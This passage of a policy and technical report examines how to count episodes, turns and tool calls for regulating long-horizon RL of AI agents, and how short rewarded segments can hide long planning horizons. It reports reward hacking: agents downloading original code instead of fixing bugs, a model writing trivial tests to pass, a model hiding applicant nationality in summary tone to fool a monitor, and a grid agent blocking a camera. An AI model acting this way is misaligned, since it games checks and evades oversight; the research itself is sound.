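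### Where an episode ends

Published definitions of an episode differ so much that the same rollout can count as one episode or hundreds. In Yang and colleagues' survey, an episode is one generated response, so the published QwenGyre rollout would contain 636 episodes of one turn each. Chen and colleagues define an episode as a complete attempt at a task that ends in success, failure or a time-out, which makes the rollout a single episode.

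*Handling Time Limits*, a page in the documentation for the widely used RL environment library Gymnasium, distinguishes two ways an episode can end. An episode *terminates* when it reaches an ending defined by the task, such as success or a robot falling over. It is *truncated* when something outside the task stops it, such as a time limit added for convenience. A time limit that is part of the task counts as termination, provided the agent can observe how much time remains. In both cases, the program has to reset the environment before the next episode.

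The distinction affects the horizon because many RL algorithms learn from an estimate of the reward still to come. For an ordinary step, the learning target is

r + γV(next state),

where r is the immediate reward and V the estimated future reward. At termination the target is just r, but at truncation the algorithm keeps the second term, because the episode could have continued. Suppose the last step earns nothing, the estimate is 10 and γ = 0.99. The target is 0 if the episode terminated and 9.9 if it was truncated. An agent whose episodes are cut off after 50 steps can thus learn to prepare for rewards it would expect after step 50, and a declared length of 50 would understate its horizon. QwenGyre computes its advantages from final scores without any such estimate, so the problem does not arise there.

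QwenGyre's time-outs also complicate the count. With the 122-billion-parameter model, 6.25% of rollouts reached the harness's time limit. The evaluator scored whatever work they had finished, and they stayed in the training data. Another 0.87% used up the overall time budget before producing a valid score, and the software discarded them. The discarded rollouts are likely to be among the longest, so a maximum calculated from the training data would leave out the cases a regulator would want to see. Time-outs were more frequent with the flagship model, even though Wang and colleagues had extended the limit. In the rare cases where a failed rollout leaves nothing to assess, QwenGyre inserts an empty trajectory with a reward of zero, which would lower a reported average.

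Marking the boundary at the reset avoids most of this, as QwenGyre launches a new harness and a new sealed workspace for each rollout. But a declaration would have to specify what is reset. Compaction clears the model's context but leaves the workspace unchanged, so it should not end an episode. The final reward normally coincides with the reset, unless a developer divides a task into separately rewarded parts.

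### What counts as a turn

The published rollout had about 636 turns if each tool result ends a turn, but only one if a turn lasts from one user instruction to the next, as in ordinary conversation. The specification was the only outside instruction.

Counting the messages labelled as coming from the user would give yet another total. After compaction, the harness puts the summary into a new user message, and each sub-agent receives its assignment as a user message. The published rollout had at least eight user messages, two for the main agent and six for the sub-agents. The harness or the main agent wrote all but the first.

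Turns between user instructions indicate how long a deployed agent works before a person says anything. In training, the figure would be one for both a short web search and a four-hour programming task.

Software companies have begun to standardise how they log agents, but their standards do not settle how to count episodes or turns. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, still marked as under development in April 2026, names operations such as chat requests, agent invocations and tool executions. It has no name for a turn or an episode, but it does provide an identifier for a conversation, with OpenAI's Assistant threads and Amazon's agent sessions as examples. Chen and colleagues point out that a session depends on the interface and may contain no complete episode or many.

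These sources share one unit, the model call. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, one record covers one request to a model, which returns a response or a tool call. QwenGyre's relay also logs each model call, because the training software needs every response and the text that preceded it.

Even counting model calls requires a rule about repeats. When QwenGyre moves processors between running the model and updating it, it cancels unfinished requests and resends them elsewhere, and those duplicates should not count. The software from He and colleagues handles network failures by keeping only the last of several requests with the same prompt. That is sensible for training, but if a harness deliberately sent the model the same prompt five times and chose the best answer, the data would contain one call instead of five.

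### What counts as a tool call

In the published rollout, the model requested four sub-agents in a single response. The harness allowed only two to run at once and returned an error for the other two. This counts as one tool call if we count responses, two if we count sub-agents that started, or four if we count requests. Wang and colleagues define a tool call as each invocation of a tool, which rules out counting responses but doesn't settle whether rejected requests count.

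Starting a sub-agent might not count as a tool call. OpenTelemetry's list has separate operations for invoking an agent, executing a tool and retrieving documents, so a developer that reported only tool executions could leave out both delegations and document searches. If a delegation does count, the developer still has to decide whether to include the sub-agent's own calls, as Osogami's action graphs would. QwenGyre's records make it practical to include them, because Wang and colleagues can match the text of the main agent's request to the first message a sub-agent received, without help from the harness. But if a harness sent its sub-agents' requests to another company's model, the relay would not log them.

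Code is the hardest case. One command in the published rollout ran 259 software tests and reported success, although several required components were missing. The relay logs this as one command and its output, just as it would log a command that sent 259 emails.

Counting what happens inside a command requires records from the workspace itself. He et al. blocked all network connections from the workspace except those to approved services, because their agents had learned to download the original source code instead of fixing the bug. A developer with similar restrictions could also count the requests that get through, but the count would include much routine traffic, since installing one package may take dozens of requests.

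### An invented rollout under four counting rules

Suppose a main agent receives one programming task and writes 100 working responses. Ninety contain one tool call each, eight each contain five parallel file reads, one starts four sub-agents, and the last contains no tool calls. One of the 90 single calls runs a script that sends 200 requests to a website. After the 60th working response, the harness has the main agent summarise its history. Each sub-agent writes 30 responses, 29 of which contain one tool call each. The rollout receives one reward at the end.

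| Counting rule | Episodes | Turns in the longest episode | Most tool calls in an episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each response is an episode | 221 | 1 | 5 |
| Each trajectory is an episode; simultaneous calls count once | 6 | 61 | 60 |
| The rollout is one episode; only the main agent's calls count | 1 | 101 | 134 |
| The rollout is one episode; sub-agents' calls and the script's requests count | 1 | 221 | 450 |

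The declared maximum ranges from 5 to 450. A cap of 50 would allow the rollout only under the first rule, while a cap of 100 would allow it under both. The developer could honestly use either. A published survey defines an episode as a single response, while the training software processes trajectories.

The second rule also rewards a change that has little to do with safety. If the harness compacted each agent's history after every 20 working responses, the longest trajectory would contain 20 tool calls instead of 60, but the whole rollout would contain the same calls plus seven more summaries.

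### What a declaration would have to define

The following definitions would remove most of these choices.

1. An episode runs from one reset of the workspace to the next. It includes all work that contributed to the same reward, by the main agent, sub-agents and any helpers running on other models, whether or not the developer trained on it. If one reward depends on work from both sides of a reset, both sides belong to the same episode.
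2. A turn is one response from a model to any agent in the episode. Requests that the software resends after a technical failure do not count.
3. A tool call is each request for a tool or a sub-agent, including simultaneous and rejected requests. Sub-agents' calls count too. The developer reports the external requests made by code on a separate line.
4. The developer reports tokens and wall-clock time for the same episodes, separating the tokens that the model generated from those it read.
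5. For every quantity, the developer reports the limit set before training, and then the maximum, mean, median and 90th and 99th percentiles. These cover every rollout that started, including those it discarded.
6. The reward rule covers what the evaluator assesses, when the score becomes final, how time-outs are scored, the discount factor, and whether the algorithm estimates rewards beyond the end of an episode.
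7. The developer reports the share of training compute spent on episodes of each length, including both generating the rollouts and updating the model.
8. The developer names the harness and its version, with its settings for compaction and sub-agents.

Naming the harness matters because the same model and tasks can produce different counts in different software. *ClawGym II* (2026) trained one copy of a 30-billion-parameter model through Claude Code and another through OpenClaw, a harness for personal-assistant tasks. On PinchBench, a test for agents, the Claude Code copy gained 17.28 points and the OpenClaw copy gained 11.71. A third copy, trained through both harnesses, did at least as well as the other two. A declaration of that training would need separate figures for each harness.

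Token counts need a rule for repeated text because a harness sends the history again with every request. If each of 100 requests contains the whole history so far, and the history grows by 1,000 tokens each time, the model reads about 5 million tokens, although the history never exceeds 100,000. OpenTelemetry's conventions count all the input to each request, including text the provider has cached from earlier requests. Wang and colleagues include the repetition when they describe rollouts of about a million tokens, but their charts of the distribution count repeated text once. Generated tokens don't need this rule, since the model writes each one only once.

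Measuring episodes in hours accounts for long-running experiments that counts of tool calls and tokens miss. But the hours fall when several helper agents work in parallel or the hardware improves, so a developer could halve its declared hours without changing what the agent does. Wang and colleagues chart rollout time, tokens, tool calls and trajectories, which suggests that a developer training at this scale already has most of the figures.

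Asking for the distribution reveals any long episodes, even when most are short. The next table describes an invented training run that mixes four kinds of task.

| Task | Share of episodes | Turns per episode | Tokens generated per episode | Share of all generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers | 70% | 1 | 10,000 | 18% |
| Web searches | 20% | 40 | 40,000 | 21% |
| Software repair | 9% | 200 | 200,000 | 46% |
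| Building repositories | 1% | 600 | 600,000 | 15% |

The median episode has one turn and the mean is about 33, so a limit of 50 turns on the average would allow this run, even though episodes of 200 turns or more produced over 60% of the tokens. The maximum of 600 turns would show that long episodes exist, but not whether they were a brief experiment or the main purpose of the run. The share of compute used for long episodes shows that, provided it includes the compute for generating rollouts, because a developer that trains on only one trajectory from each long rollout uses much less compute for the updates.

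### The count with the least discretion, and its false alarms

The number of model responses in the whole rollout leaves a developer less room for interpretation than the other quantities do. The developer doesn't have to decide whether a delegation is a tool call, how to count simultaneous requests or whether a summary starts a new episode. The training software also has to log responses accurately, because it cannot train on text it has not recorded. An inspector could compare the declared total with those logs. The count is 221 in the invented rollout and about 636 in the published one.

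The count misses work that a model packs into a single response, such as the script with 200 web requests. Counting external requests and hours would reveal some of this work, but not a script that runs quickly inside the workspace.

The false alarms come mostly from rollouts that do many things in parallel but have no long sequence of steps. Suppose a research tool's main agent gives each of 200 sub-agents one document to summarize, then combines the summaries. The rollout contains 202 responses, nearly as many as the invented programming task, although each sub-agent responds only once. A cap of 100 would forbid training the tool this way. Counting every external request as a tool call would produce even more false alarms, since an assistant that ran one script to check 200 prices would exceed the same cap after a single decision.

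Measuring the longest chain of responses in which each depends on the one before would distinguish these cases. The chain has three responses for the document tool (assign, summarise, combine) and 131 for the programming task, if the main agent waits while its four sub-agents work in parallel. But someone has to establish which responses depended on which, and agents that share a workspace can influence each other through files without exchanging messages. To avoid relying on the developer's judgment, a regulator could use the total number of responses to decide which training runs need a closer look, then let the developer present the shorter chain as evidence that a run was harmless.

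## Long tasks trained as short rewarded segments

Under the definitions above, a developer can't shorten an episode by cutting a rollout into pieces that share one score. But the definitions don't cover a reward that is given immediately and includes a forecast of much later results. Training on such a reward can favour the same actions as training on the later results themselves. A developer could therefore truthfully report short episodes, no reward delay and a horizon of one step for a run that trains a model to make long plans. Researchers developed the theory behind such rewards before today's language models, to make learning faster. Developers of agents now use versions of it because long rollouts are expensive and hard to learn from.

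### Adding a forecast to the reward

An agent learns slowly if its only reward comes at the end of a long task, so engineers often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. These rewards can change what the agent learns. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball. It might learn to repeatedly touch the ball and move away instead of trying to win.

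In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of bonus that avoids this problem. (Russell later co-wrote the proposal to ban long-term planning agents.) The designer gives every state s, meaning every situation the agent can be in, a number Φ(s), its potential. An action that takes the agent from s to s′ then earns

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where r is the original reward. Suppose that γ = 1, contact with the ball has a potential of 1 and every other situation has a potential of 0. Touching the ball then earns 1 and moving away costs 1, so the loop earns nothing.

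*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short proof that the bonus never changes which policy (rule for choosing actions) is best. Over an episode of T steps, each intermediate potential enters the total once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain:

G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

where T is an exponent. The agent's choices cannot affect its starting state, so Φ(s₀) is a constant. The other term vanishes if γ is below 1, the potentials are bounded and the task goes on forever. If the task ends, the designer has to give every final state a potential of zero, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. Under these conditions all policies keep their ranking, whatever potentials the designer chose for the other states.

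The choice of potential affects how fast the agent learns. *EvIL* (2024) attributes the speed-up to a shorter effective planning horizon, because a potential that reflects future reward lets the agent find the best action without looking as far ahead. With a perfect potential, the agent needs to look only one step ahead.

### One-step training that picks the distant reward

Suppose an agent chooses between an option that gives a reward of 1 immediately and another that gives nothing for two steps and then 10, and the task's rewards are not discounted. Myopic training (γ = 0) compares only immediate rewards, so it favours the first option. If the potential of each state is the highest total reward still available from it (the optimal value function, V*), then the potential is 10 at the start, 10 during the wait and 0 once the task is over.

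| Action | Raw reward | Potential before | Potential after | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | −9 |
| Wait, first step | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Wait, second step | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Collect the 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Myopic training on the shaped rewards favours waiting, because 0 is better than −9. The shaping formula uses γ = 1 and the learning algorithm has a separate setting, γ = 0, so a developer asked for "the discount factor" could answer 0.

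The result holds for any task. The expected value of r + γV*(s′) is the most reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, which researchers write as Q*(s, a). With Φ = V*, the expected shaped reward is therefore

Q*(s, a) − V*(s),

the action's advantage. (GRPO's advantage compares a rollout with its group's average, whereas this one compares an action with the best action available.) It is 0 for the best action in every state and negative for any worse action. An agent that learns only to maximise its next shaped reward therefore learns the best long-term policy.

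The forecast doesn't have to be accurate. In the example, Φ(s₀) is subtracted from both options, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Waiting earns more whenever the potential after the first step of waiting is above 1, so an estimate of 2 works as well as the true value of 10. A choice between options of nearly equal value would need a better estimate. The potential also has to be zero once the task ends. If it stayed at 10, taking the 1 would earn 1 + 10 − 10 = 1, and myopic training would favour it again.

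Language model developers already use this formula in PPO. PPO credits each token with the change in prediction r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is a shaped reward with the second network's prediction V as the potential. At λ = 0 a token gets no credit for later changes, so judging by the settings alone, the horizon would seem to be one token. Zhang also describes Process Reward Learning, a 2026 method that derives the best reward for each step of a model's reasoning. That reward is again an advantage, under a version of RL that also rewards some randomness in the model's choices.

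A developer can even remove the bonus from the rewards. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* considers an agent that keeps a running estimate of each action's value. If those estimates are initially based on the potential, the agent makes the same updates throughout learning as one that receives the shaped rewards. An inspector reading the reward log would see only raw rewards. The proof doesn't cover language models trained with GRPO, which keep no such estimates, but it shows that a developer can put the forecast in the starting point of training instead of the rewards.

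### Episodes that end before the task does

Reward shaping can change the best policy when training episodes stop after a fixed number of steps, H. As *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, the total reward then includes a leftover term, γᴴΦ(s_H), which depends on the agent's state when the episode stops. This term distorts the objective if the task ends there. But if the task would have continued, a good potential for that last state represents the reward the agent could still have earned.

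In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) deliberately add such a term and call the method partial-episode bootstrapping. This is the truncation rule from the previous section. The only change it required in their PPO code was to keep using the value estimate when a time limit ended an episode.

The first test used a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20. Each move cost 1, and each episode started in a random cell and lasted at most three steps. An agent that knew its remaining time, and treated the limit as part of the task, learned to go to the nearest goal it could reach in time and to stay still if it could reach neither. The agent with partial-episode bootstrapping learned to head for the larger goal from anywhere, even from cells too far away to reach it in one episode.

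It could learn this because each cell's value comes from its neighbour's. The cell next to the larger goal is worth 49, which is the 50 for reaching the goal minus 1 for the move. With γ = 0.99, the next cell out is worth −1 + 0.99 × 49, or about 47.5, and a cell four moves away is worth about 44.6. Moving to the smaller goal from the cell beside it is worth only 19. The values passed back from cell to cell across many episodes, even though no episode lasted four moves.

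Pardo and colleagues also trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to hop forward. One agent, trained with the time limit as part of the task, learned to throw itself forward just before the end of a 300-step episode. Another, trained with partial-episode bootstrapping in episodes of only 200 steps, learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. In another test, a ball had to push a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually long enough to reach one target, and the agent trained with bootstrapping did far better over 1,000 steps than one trained with ordinary PPO.

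The Hopper result is weaker evidence of planning than the 5,000-fold difference in length suggests. Hopping repeats one short cycle, and with γ = 0.99 the effective horizon was about 100 steps, shorter than one training episode. The grid result is better evidence that short episodes can teach an agent to pursue a goal beyond their end, though the task is far simpler than anything a language model does.

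An algorithm can learn to predict reward over a long horizon even if each update looks only one step ahead. *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis, Chan and colleagues, 2019) trains a separate value estimate for each horizon. The one-step estimate learns the immediate reward. The two-step estimate learns the immediate reward plus the one-step estimate of the next state, and so on up to H steps. Each update uses one reward and one existing estimate, but the last estimate covers H steps.

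A developer of language agents could combine these ideas to train on a programming task that takes 500 tool calls. The developer saves the workspace after every 50 calls in earlier runs and starts separate training episodes from the saved copies. Each episode ends after 50 calls, and its reward includes a value estimate for the final workspace. Because the software resets the workspace each time and no reward depends directly on work from both sides of a reset, the developer could declare 50 calls even under the stricter definition in the previous section. GRPO has no value network to supply the estimate, but Zhang lists two methods for agents, ArCHer and AgentPRM, that learn values in a similar way.

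### Dividing a final score among the steps

Return decomposition starts from a complete episode and divides its score among the steps. In *RUDDER* (2018), a network learns to predict an episode's final score from the part of the episode it has seen so far. Each step then receives the change that it made to the prediction:

cₜ = R̂(steps up to t) − R̂(steps up to t−1).

Suppose an agent is fixing a bug, and the network predicts a 40% chance of success at the start. The prediction rises to 55% when the agent opens the right file, falls to 25% after a bad edit, rises to 45% when a test exposes the mistake, and reaches 100% when the correct fix passes. The four steps receive rewards of +0.15, −0.30, +0.20 and +0.55, which add up to 0.60, the difference between the final score of 1 and the initial prediction. Reward shaping with the prediction as the potential would give the same rewards.

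The advantage of this method grows with the delay. In one of RUDDER's experiments, Monte Carlo learning, which credits each action with the full score that followed, needed about 3 times as much training as RUDDER at a delay of 10 and 13 times as much at a delay of 35. Q-learning, a standard one-step method, needed about 19 and 100 times as much at the same delays. These were artificial tasks with designed delays, so the ratios are weak evidence of how much a language agent would gain.

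*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes two simpler ways to divide a score. One spreads the score evenly over all the steps, and the other trains on random samples of steps instead of the whole episode.

Many step-level rewards in language-model training work on the same principle. Math-Shepherd, a method in Zhang's survey, has a model finish a mathematical solution several times from each step and labels the step correct if enough of the attempts reach the right answer. A reward model trained on those labels can then score a new step as soon as it appears, but the score predicts whether the solution will eventually succeed. SPRO needs no separate reward model. It removes a step and credits it with the resulting drop in the estimated chance of a correct answer. Its developers report 3.4 times the training efficiency of GRPO.

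Chen and colleagues found that researchers create more of these step-level signals as tasks get longer. A regulator would therefore see more training runs with short reward delays even if no developer were trying to avoid a limit.

### Agent runs as single-call examples

*Agent Lightning* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft software that trains agents without requiring developers to rewrite them. The software records each call to the model as a separate training example with its input, output and reward. In one case, an agent calls the model twice, first to write a search query and then, after retrieving passages, to answer a question. Only the answer is scored, and the software assigns that score to the query as well.

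Splitting runs this way lets developers use RL algorithms designed for single answers without changing them. The input to a call can be a summary of earlier work, which would be awkward if every call had to fit into one continuous text. Splitting also avoids training on the very long sequences that result from joining all the calls together. Luo and colleagues reported steady improvement in writing database queries, answering questions with a Wikipedia search tool, and doing arithmetic with a calculator.

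If each example counted as an episode, the developer would report one turn. Yet the training favours the same behaviour as training on whole runs. In its basic form, the update that RL makes for a run is a sum with one term for each call:

Σₜ (R − b) ∇ log π(outputₜ | inputₜ)

Here R is the run's final score and b is the average score it is compared with. The rest of each term is the direction in which to change the weights to make that output more probable. Agent Lightning stores the terms as separate examples, each with the same R, and their total stays the same apart from differences in batching and in how the software computes the average. A call early in the run still gets credit for a result 40 calls later.

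The 2026 version by He and colleagues also gives every piece of a rollout the same reward, so splitting the rollout does not shorten the reward horizon. With about 6,000 training examples, it raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 41.8% to 56.4%. He and colleagues leave open how to divide credit better among the pieces.

Luo and colleagues also describe an option that creates rewards during the run from monitoring data, such as whether a tool call returned an error. Each reward depends only on what has already happened, but the software adds it to the run's total and gives every call that total, so a tool error at call 30 can reduce the credit for call 1.

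### KLong: recordings in pieces and a rising time limit

*KLong* describes an agent built mainly to reproduce published machine-learning research. A complete task can take more than 12 hours, which the agent's developers considered too long for end-to-end RL, so training cuts long tasks in two ways.

The developers started with recordings of Claude 4.5 Sonnet reproducing papers. The recordings were longer than the model's context window, so the developers cut them into overlapping pieces. Each piece began with the task description and the part where Claude read the paper, then continued with a later stretch of work. The model learned to imitate the actions in each piece. The RL stages that followed had rising time limits, and the developers again cut each rollout into overlapping pieces. A judge model scored the reproduced code against a list of criteria.

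The scores below are averages on PaperBench, a test in which agents try to reproduce 20 research papers.

| Training so far | PaperBench score |
|---|---|
| General fine-tuning | 38.63 |
| Plus recordings in pieces | 55.92 |
| Plus RL, 2-hour limit | 57.29 |
| Plus RL, 4-hour limit | 58.65 |
| Plus RL, 6-hour limit | 62.59 |

Most of the improvement came from training on the recordings, which involved no RL episodes. After that stage, the model worked for an average of 733 turns and 8.9 hours per test task, up from 115 turns and 1.5 hours, so it was already working for longer than any of the later RL time limits allowed. RL added less than 7 points. Each stage also meant more training, so the scores don't show how much of that gain came from the longer limits.

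The benefit outside research reproduction was small. The final model fixed 314 of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, up from 304 before RL, and completed 8 of 48 hard command-line tasks, up from 7. Its success rate on a security test rose from 5.0% to 7.7%.

*KLong* also shows how a detail in the reward can change what a developer should declare. In the paper's formulas, each piece of a rollout has its own reward, and a judge scores the reproduced code. The paper doesn't specify whether the judge scores the code as it stood at the end of that piece or at the end of the whole rollout. In the first case, the reward for a piece from the first hour doesn't depend on later work. In the second, that piece also gets credit for up to five more hours of work, even though its declared length would be the same.

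### What a declaration would have to add

The form proposed in the previous section covers when a score becomes final and whether the algorithm estimates rewards beyond the end of an episode. To deal with short segments, a regulator would need to ask more broadly whether any reward or value estimate that affects a segment's training depends on events after the segment ends. If so, the developer should state how much later those events can be, in steps and in hours.

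The question should also cover how training data is selected. *KLong* kept recordings partly based on the judge's score, so a piece from the first hour could enter training because the finished work scored well. Selection weights that piece 1 or 0 depending on later events, much as a reward would.

The table gives the answers for the training described in this section. The last column covers estimates by a model trained on the outcomes of other runs.

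| Training | Segment | Depends on later events in the same run? | Depends on a learned forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rewards, γ = 0 | 1 step | No | No |
| Shaped rewards, γ = 0 | 1 step | No | Yes, if the potential is learned |
| Partial-episode bootstrapping | Up to the time limit | No | Yes |
| Step scores from a Math-Shepherd reward model | 1 reasoning step | No | Yes |
| Agent Lightning | 1 model call | Yes | No |
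| *KLong*, recordings | Part of a recording | Yes, through selection | No |
| *KLong*, RL | Part of a rollout | Yes, if the judge scores the finished rollout | No |

For R1-Zero, the answer to both questions would be no, because its reward depended only on the response itself. The questions would therefore not flag long responses written without tools, which a limit on tokens would forbid. They would flag a chatbot that is rewarded for a single reply if the user returns within a week. That chatbot's training has one turn, no tool calls and a short response, so it would look more harmless than R1-Zero's on a form that covered only episodes.

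### How hard the answer is to establish

An inspector with access to the training software could test whether a segment's reward depends on later events in the same run. The inspector would take a saved rollout, change its final score, and rerun the code that turns rollouts into training examples. If the reward or weight of an early segment changes, that segment's training depends on the final score. The test requires no training and little computation. The inspector would also have to repeat it with other late events, such as a tool result or a user's next visit, and confirm that the developer used the same code in the actual training run.

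This test doesn't detect a learned forecast. In the worked example, changing the 10 to a 0 after the agent has chosen leaves the shaped rewards of −9 and 0 unchanged, because the potential already contained the expected 10. The inspector would have to find out where the potential came from. For a reward model, that means checking what event its training labels recorded and how long after each scored step that event happened. Math-Shepherd's labels come from the end of the solution, so its horizon is the rest of the solution even though the score is immediate.

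A forecast may also depend on other forecasts. In the method of De Asis and colleagues, the estimate for 500 steps is learned from the estimate for 499, which is learned from the one for 498, and so on. A developer who reported how far each update looks ahead would report one step at every stage, and readers would find the 500-step horizon only by following the whole chain.

Their method nevertheless gives developers a way to certify a limit. Most value estimates are trained partly on their own predictions, so only the discount factor limits how far ahead they reach. A fixed-horizon estimate for H steps sums only the next H rewards. The agent doesn't necessarily lose much. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a 500-step estimate differs from an unlimited one by at most 0.66, out of a possible total of 100. The certificate would still depend on the rewards being raw, because a forecast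 built into each reward would also be included in a one-step estimate.

Zhang proposes a form for research papers, called a CA-ID Card, that a regulator could adapt. A researcher who claims to have measured the credit for an action would state the unit of action, what the method assumes about the state, how it continues the task after the action, and over what horizon. The researcher would also say whether the credit enters training through the reward, the advantage, the learning target or the weight of an example. These entries cover most of the channels in the table. However, Zhang designed the card to test scientific claims, and a regulator would have to add the training history of any model that supplies the estimates.

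Developers may not know how their own reward model or judge was trained. A company might download a reward model that another group trained on undisclosed data, or use a general language model as the judge. A language model rating the first step of a research project can draw on what it has read about how such projects turn out, even if nobody trained it on long runs of that task. A person who gives approval rewards without waiting for results relies on experience in much the same way. An inspector could confirm that neither judge saw later events, but would have no record of how far ahead either one was predicting.

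## Training with a reward horizon of one step

Most of the short horizons in the previous section served to make training cheaper or faster. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), uses a short horizon as a safety measure. Training credits each action only with its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be later. Filan (2025), introducing an interview with co-author David Lindner, describes this as optimising actions against a human's sense of whether they are generally good.

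The method targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. A chatbot that flatters its user to get a better rating can do so in a single reply. Multi-step reward hacking takes at least two steps, none of which would earn the high reward alone, as when an agent disables a camera and then does what the camera would have caught. Developers usually change the reward once they notice a hack, but Farquhar and colleagues want to protect against multi-step hacks that nobody notices.

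### What the agent has a reason to control

MONA drops the later rewards from the return that ordinary RL tries to raise. In state s, training favours the action a with the highest value of

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward from the task and rᴬ is the approval reward, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule, a reward model or another language model. It can take as long as it needs, but it must not look at what the action actually led to.

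The overseer's approval acts as a form of reward shaping, so if it is perfect, one-step training still finds the best long-term policy. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if an imperfect overseer's approval equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after the action, the trained agent earns at least as much as the expert from every starting point, whereas perfect imitation would only match the expert. A one-step horizon therefore doesn't confine the agent to short tasks, but the agent relies on the overseer to judge the long-term effects of its actions.

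MONA's safety claim rests on a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive on something if it could score higher by controlling that thing directly. In a causal diagram, this requires a chain of arrows from the action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the action. In ordinary RL, the action affects the present state and, through it, every later state in the episode. All the later rewards count, so the agent has an incentive to control all of those states and rewards. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval reward count, so the agent has control incentives only on those rewards and the immediate state.

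The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval, for example by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. The theorem also doesn't rule out hacking by accident or from a habit the agent acquired before RL. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes an incentive but provides no guarantee about the agent's behavior.

### Two experiments with two steps

In the first step of the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash received a programming problem and wrote ten tests for the solution. In the second step it wrote the solution, which earned a reward based on how many of those tests it passed. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for how well they covered the problem. Ordinary RL and MONA used the same scores and differed only in whether the reward for the solution also counted towards the tests.

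Suppose that ten varied tests and ten copies of one easy test both score 1 for correctness, with a weight of 0.1, and that the model's code passes half of the varied tests but all of the easy ones. Ordinary RL also credits the tests with the fraction that the code passes, so the varied tests get 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 and the easy ones get 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. MONA credits both with 0.1, so training neither favors nor discourages the easy tests.

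After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary RL was hacking heavily. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then a solution that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model sorted the list. It earned less reward in training but did better on a separate set of thorough tests. The ordinary model had already begun to write narrower tests after 300 to 400 steps, before the training curves clearly showed any hacking. The team had to tell the model to act as a "bad programmer" because it otherwise solved such problems too well for RL to improve it.

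The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model summarised an application in the first step and accepted or rejected it in the second, seeing only its summary. A monitor, another copy of the same model, penalised any summary that discussed nationality. The "correct" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, and the team constructed the data so that whether income exceeded expenses predicted this decision 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

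The model trained with ordinary RL scored above 0.4 and received almost no penalties from the monitor. When Farquhar and colleagues swapped the nationalities but left the rest of the applications and the correct answers unchanged, its score fell sharply. It had been encoding the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it praised a "very low debt-to-income ratio". For an otherwise identical English teacher, it warned of very little disposable income. The MONA model scored about 0.4 with or without the swap.

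It is less clear that the monitor caused the model to hide the information. In one run, the team accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model received more reward for discussing nationality, and ordinary RL still produced coded summaries. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was disinclined to mention nationality before training began. Ordinary RL also doesn't always find a hack. In another experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the team expected ordinary RL to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this during training but settled on the same bidding as under MONA, and the team left the experiment out of its main results.

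Both successful experiments would produce the following declaration.

| | Ordinary RL | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Episode length | 2 turns | 2 turns |
| Tool calls per episode | 0 | 0 |
| Longest reward delay | 1 turn | 0 turns |
| Credit-assignment horizon | 2 turns | 1 turn |
| Multi-step reward hacking | Yes | No |

The hypothetical limits in the first section (10 tool calls, 10,000 tokens or a horizon of 10 turns) would have allowed all of these runs, including those on the programming task, where the model could write at most 8,192 tokens per episode. Only a horizon limit of one turn would have separated the runs that hacked from those that did not, because the hacks took two turns.

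### A camera and a longer horizon

The third experiment varied the horizon. In a simulated 4 × 4 grid, an agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a box entering the hole, or after 50 moves. The agent can hack this setup by first blocking the camera with a box, which lets it push both boxes into the hole. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the reward, and each move subtracts 0.01. If the intended solution took 6 moves and the hack took 16, their total rewards would be 0.94 and 1.84.

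Farquhar and colleagues computed the agent's policy with value iteration, an exact calculation that can look ahead any chosen number of steps, rather than training a language model. They tried horizons from 1 to 50. The approval came from the value function of a policy that pushes in only one box, sometimes with random errors added. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent did what its designers wanted. As the horizon lengthened, it hacked from more starting positions. With less accurate approval, it needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons still gave strong performance without hacking.

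The team then varied the hack so that an agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. The safe horizon therefore depends on the length of the shortest hack, much as it depends in Cohen's argument on how quickly an agent could seize control of its reward. Farquhar and colleagues note that developers won't know the length of the shortest hack in practice and will have to estimate it conservatively.

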